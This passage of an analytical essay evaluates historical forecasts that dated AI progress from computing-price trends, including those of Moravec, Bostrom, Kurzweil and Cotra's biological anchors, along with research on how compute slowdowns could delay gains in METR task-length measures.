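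Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, would normally come out in January 2027, but one source expects it around the middle of the year. A January release would prove little about whether compute is the limit, because Moonshot could have trained K4 on rented chips before the licence deadline, so the model after K4 will be a better test.

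## The record of forecasts that dated AI progress from hardware trends

The best tests of the chip restrictions are still a year or more away. But people have used the price of computing to forecast dates for AI since the 1970s, and some of those dates have passed, so some of the forecasts can already be checked.

A forecast that dates AI progress from hardware trends usually combines three predictions: when a part will reach a certain price, when that price will make some system feasible, and when AI will show the capability. Each can be wrong independently of the others. Prices are the easiest to predict, and researchers have tested only the price predictions on dozens of cases.

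### How well trends predict prices

To test a trend rule, researchers pick a past year, fit the rule only to prices up to that year and compare its forecasts with the actual later prices. They repeat this for every year they can. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules this way on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer.

Under Moore's law, in the general form that Nagy and colleagues used, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The other rules used annual production or combined several of these variables. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past prices well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

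Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years, as Moore's law predicts. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a forecast is right. Their forecasts differ when production suddenly speeds up, as it has for AI chips, because only Wright's law then predicts a faster fall in price.

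Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They assumed that a price changes each year by a steady percentage plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. A forecaster also has to estimate the steady percentage from a few years of data, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. For a forecast h years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes:

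expected squared error is proportional to h + h²/m

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from misestimating the trend. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation.

| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

A formula for how forecast errors grow with the time horizon was tested against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it.

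For dating AI progress, the error that matters is the error in years. The price of memory chips (DRAM) fell by 0.45 a year on the natural-logarithm scale, or about 36%, with a yearly fluctuation of 0.38. A ten-year forecast based on 16 past changes has a typical error of 4.0 × 0.38 = 1.5 on the same scale, so the predicted price would be wrong by a factor of about 4.6. At 0.45 a year, that error equals 3.4 years of progress. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to about four and a half years.

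Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster fluctuate more, nearly in proportion. The price of a fast-improving part is therefore harder to predict than the price of a slow-improving one, but when it will reach a target price is not much harder to predict. For both kinds of part, a ten-year forecast of that date is typically off by a few years.

The method's central forecast for solar panels, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, was that prices would fall about 10% a year. The estimated chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 was 5%. By 2024 panels sold for roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 money. That was far below the central forecast of 27 cents but still inside the 95% range of about 6 cents to $1.28.

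These tests somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting from an early year could not have known which to leave out. The model also fits this year's memory shortage poorly. Buyers paid about four and a half times as much per unit of DRAM as a year before, whereas the trend predicted a fall of a third. The gap is about five times the usual yearly fluctuation, which should almost never happen if shocks are normally distributed, as the model assumes.

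Even so, prices seem to be more predictable than breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the technologies that the magazine *Technology Review* had picked as coming breakthroughs, and judged the forecasts poor. It attributes the poor results to an emphasis on new science and suggests watching for components that improve quickly over decades, such as microprocessors and memory. This suggestion is sensible but has no forecasting record.

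### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. In MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

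retina = 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

brain = 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second

The 100,000 is his estimate of the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. By his own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give 10^12, which is 100 times lower.

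He argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so human-like machines would make sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, so they needed 200,000 times more computing power, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if computers doubled in power every year, until 2024 if they doubled every 18 months, and until 2033 if they doubled every two years. He expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

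Moravec's hardware forecast has held up fairly well. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a $999 gaming card released in early 2025, does 5.6 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers and more than 10^14 on the shorter numbers that neural networks use. But Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, and a general-purpose processor at that price still reaches less than a hundredth of his target.

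His forecast for capabilities covers a longer period. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. In 1998, arithmetic was already under water, and chess and theorem proving were next. Hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he expected to go under within half a century. That order looks right so far. AI systems now prove theorems at research level, while none of the language models in this autumn's humanoid robot test got any laundry into a washing machine.

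He also expected the learning to happen at a factory, on large computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, and customers to receive finished copies. Companies train and distribute models in much the same way today. He was wrong about spending, since companies now pay hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single model.

The 1998 forecast was the latest of several. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounts how his estimates had changed:

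| When he made it | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, in a project on the scale of Apollo | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

The second row is the most informative, because its date has passed. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 reached 10^12 operations a second, as he had predicted some twenty years earlier, and supercomputers passed 10^13 soon afterwards. Neither milestone led to human-level AI. This does not quite refute him, because the owners used these machines for physics and AI researchers rarely had access to them. Still, his correct hardware forecast did not help predict when the capability would arrive.

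Moravec himself had explained why AI progress could lag behind hardware trends. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs ran at around 1 MIPS throughout. Research budgets shrank as fast as prices fell, so laboratories went from multimillion-dollar machines to $10,000 workstations of similar speed. A forecast made in 1960 from the price of computing would have predicted decades of progress that researchers lacked the computing power to make.

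Software is the other weak point in Moravec's forecast. In the 1970s Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, argued that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Chess gives this view some support. To check his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power, Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to the game. Hippke's later experiments suggest that a 2016 program could have played at Kasparov's level on a mid-1990s desktop computer, which had 30 to 100 MIPS. If so, that standard of chess needed at most 1/30,000 of the computing power that Moravec's check assumed.

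### Bostrom and Kurzweil

The philosopher Nick Bostrom added an upper limit to the estimate. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, supposed that a computer might have to imitate every neuron separately:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 connections × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 and took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower limit. The fastest computer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, so it was about 6 doublings below the lower limit and 16 below the upper one. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to pass the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

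Both forecasts were right. BlueGene/L, which could in principle have trained GPT-2, passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. He had warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, so the method worked further ahead than he had claimed it would.

For software, Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012. AlexNet's appearance that year was a coincidence. It owed little to new discoveries about the brain, and its creators trained it by backpropagation, which Bostrom had said scaled poorly and worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons.

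Nick Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" made a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, within the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had meant only to set out the arguments in favour, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. The forecast would therefore be hard to score as a success or a failure whatever happens.

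In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought a similar calculation to a much wider audience. He estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that by about 2019 and machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which looks back at several such forecasts, lists Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, as having predicted as early as about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s.

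Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain failed. The $999 card of 2025 is 90 to 350 times too slow, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Yet his date for human-level AI, 2029, now looks reasonable to many people in the field, who thought it absurd for most of the time since he gave it. He derived that date from the $1,000 forecast, but if AI reaches human level by then, it will have done so without computing that cheap, because companies paid far more for it.

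### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but a neural network also needs computation for training. At Moravec's rate of 10^14 operations a second, a brain would perform about 10^23 operations in its first 32 years. OpenAI used roughly that many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the model fell far short of an adult's abilities.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore asked how much computing it would take to train such a system. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was trying to date transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knew how much training that would require, she used several comparisons with biology and gave each a weight. Epoch AI summarises them:

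| Basis of the comparison | Typical training compute, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood and youth | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 10^37 | 20% |
| A network with as many settings as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
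| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% allowed for the possibility that every figure was too low. A network needs far more experience when feedback on whether a change helped takes a year to arrive than when it takes a second.

She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed that, in the long run, the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

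Her forecast for the size of the largest training run in 2025 was close because two errors roughly cancelled out. She assumed that the run would cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 operations to the dollar, for a total of 4 × 10^26. Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, took about 5 × 10^26. At rental prices of about $105 million for 10^26 operations, it would have cost only about half a billion dollars. Spending was therefore about half what she assumed, but a dollar bought over twice as many operations as she expected.

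The date for the capability depends mostly on what happens after 2025. In a February 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten described the calculation as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, the waiting-time formula gives a rough idea of how much the date depends on the growth of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Date when it has grown by 10^12 |
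|---|---|
| × 2.5 (Cotra's long-run assumptions multiplied together) | 2050 |
| × 3.6 (what Astral Codex Ten takes her to have expected) | 2042 |
| × 10.7 (growth since 2020, from Epoch AI's figures) | 2032 |

The 10.7 is roughly the product of 3.6 for compute and 3.0 for algorithms. Astral Codex Ten concludes that she was about right on spending and prices and wrong on algorithms. That is fair for the years up to 2025, but she also expected spending to grow much more slowly afterwards. Starting from her long-run assumptions, correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress moves the date from 2050 to 2036, and correcting only compute moves it to 2038. Her assumption that spending growth would slow therefore mattered nearly as much as her error on algorithms.

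Her estimate of algorithmic progress was less accurate than the main study she based it on, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she expected researchers to improve more slowly on broad abilities than on a narrow test. According to Astral Codex Ten, they improved faster on broad abilities, because AlexNet's task was easy and researchers had already found most of the improvements. She had also written that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

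The correction is also uncertain, because its threefold yearly gain comes from the kind of statistical estimate that, according to Whitfill's analysis of selection bias, overstates the contribution of algorithms. The 16-month halving time and the measured growth in compute give a date of 2035 instead. The original forecast still looks late, but we can't tell exactly how late by scoring it against one disputed estimate.

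In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. John Crox re-ran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures and got 2030. Cotra (2022) writes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her original median of about 2050 was close to her overall view at the time. She later moved it to 2040.

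Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, thought that critics were asking too much of Ajeya Cotra's model. He argued in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model is valuable because it limits the range of plausible dates. Training one enormous network is an expensive, brute-force way to build transformative AI, so if that would work by 2052, people will probably have found some way by then. On this reading, a forecast date that turns out to be twenty years too late would not count as an error. But a limit that loose would be little help to a government or company deciding what to do in the next five years.

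### Skill or luck

| Forecaster | Hardware forecast | What happened | Capability forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 a second for $1,000 before 2030 | Graphics cards reached it by about 2025, at low precision | Machines match every human skill by the late 2040s |
| Bostrom | Supercomputers at 10^14 in 2004–2008 and 10^17 in 2015–2024 | 2005 and 2018 | A case for superintelligence by 2033 |
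| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 a second for $1,000 by about 2019 | Still 90 to 350 times short in 2025 | Passing for human by 2029 |
| Cotra | A training run of 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 |

Nobody can score the capability forecasts yet, because none of their final dates has arrived. Three of the four hardware forecasts succeeded, but they are not independent. Bostrom took his lower limit from Moravec, and all four forecasters extended much the same trend in the price of computing. Some targets were also easy to hit. For example, Bostrom's two windows cover 15 of the 21 years from 2004 to 2024.

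Estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain range from 10^12 to 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The highest comes from a detailed simulation project that Bostrom mentions in a later postscript. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes about 35 years to cross that range. A forecaster can therefore shift the predicted date of AI by decades by choosing a different estimate, and that choice has probably sometimes reflected a view about when AI ought to arrive.

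Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes a harsher version of this complaint. The review *Bio Anchors* paraphrases him as predicting that, two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts human-level AI 30 years away. The intervals do look suspicious, since Kurzweil in about 2000 was predicting human-level AI a little under 30 years ahead, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 30 years ahead. But Kurzweil kept his date as the years passed.

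Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would find a new approach if the current one was going to take until the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten points out that no such approach has arrived, but that his preference for earlier dates still looks right because the current approach advanced faster than Cotra assumed. Bostrom's date of 2012 also looks good for a reason he did not give.

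It therefore makes more sense to judge a forecast by its reasoning than by its date. On that basis, Moravec and Cotra showed skill. Moravec saw that AI would revive once its programs got much more computing power, when many of his colleagues thought existing machines were enough. Cotra expected AI to improve through larger training runs of much the same kind of network, and for six years it largely has. Both were better at predicting what would happen than when, because the timing also depended on how much people would spend and how fast algorithms would improve.

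Even people who study spending closely find it hard to forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* projected that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's estimated cost of half a billion dollars falls within that range. But the paper also projected that costs would grow about 1.6 times a year from then on, while measured growth has been between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year. Over five years, the projected rate gives a 10-fold increase, compared with 80-fold to 500-fold at the measured rates.

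### Dating a slowdown

Newer forecasting models start from a measured trend in what AI can do instead of comparisons with the brain. METR's time horizon, described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, rates an AI model by the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person would need. The usual version requires a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

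Extending the trend assumes that whatever drives it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

growth in task length = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

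Growth here means growth in the logarithm. They also assume better algorithms come from experiments, so algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the compute used for experiments. So if all compute grows half as fast, both terms in the brackets halve, and so does the growth in task length.

The forecast takes its future path of compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which imply a marked slowdown in compute growth from about 2028. Under the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2029, but with the slowdown it would reach that rate in 2033. The slowdown would delay an 80% success rate on these tasks by seven years.

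Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If task length doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months from then on, a milestone three doublings away in 2028 arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. Reaching a given task length at an 80% success rate takes more doublings than reaching it at 50%, so the 80% milestone slips further.

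Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in method. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Two families are too few to show whether that levelling off is real, but if it is, the delays would be much longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. The same data imply that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

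The biggest assumption is that experiments need compute and that researchers cannot make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which progress depends on both human researchers and compute. In that version, halving compute growth cuts the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing as before. But their main model excludes the possibility that AI does enough of the research to speed up progress without more chips. If that happened, their dates would be too late, perhaps by many years.

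Other estimates also point to a slowdown, though sometimes a shorter one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed for the next. If the stock had been tripling every year, a tenfold increase would take about 3.1 years instead of 2.1, reducing yearly growth from 3-fold to 2.1-fold. Laboratories could delay the effect for a year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. Based on the cost of the largest data centres, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that the performance the older trend would bring in 2029 or 2030 will arrive between 2030 and 2032.

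At the end of 2026 the slowdown has not begun. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, three times as much as last year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Task lengths have been growing faster than the seven-month doubling trend. Astral Codex Ten dates the change to about 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering. The doubling time since then has been closer to four months. Compute growth did not change as sharply, which fits poorly with a model in which task length speeds up only when compute does.

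The faster pace could also make the predicted delay irrelevant for some milestones. In February 2026 the best models were close to completing day-long tasks. A working month is about 21 working days, so month-long tasks were a little over four doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, AI would reach them in the second half of 2028, about when the slowdown is predicted to begin. If each takes four months, AI would reach them in the summer of 2027.
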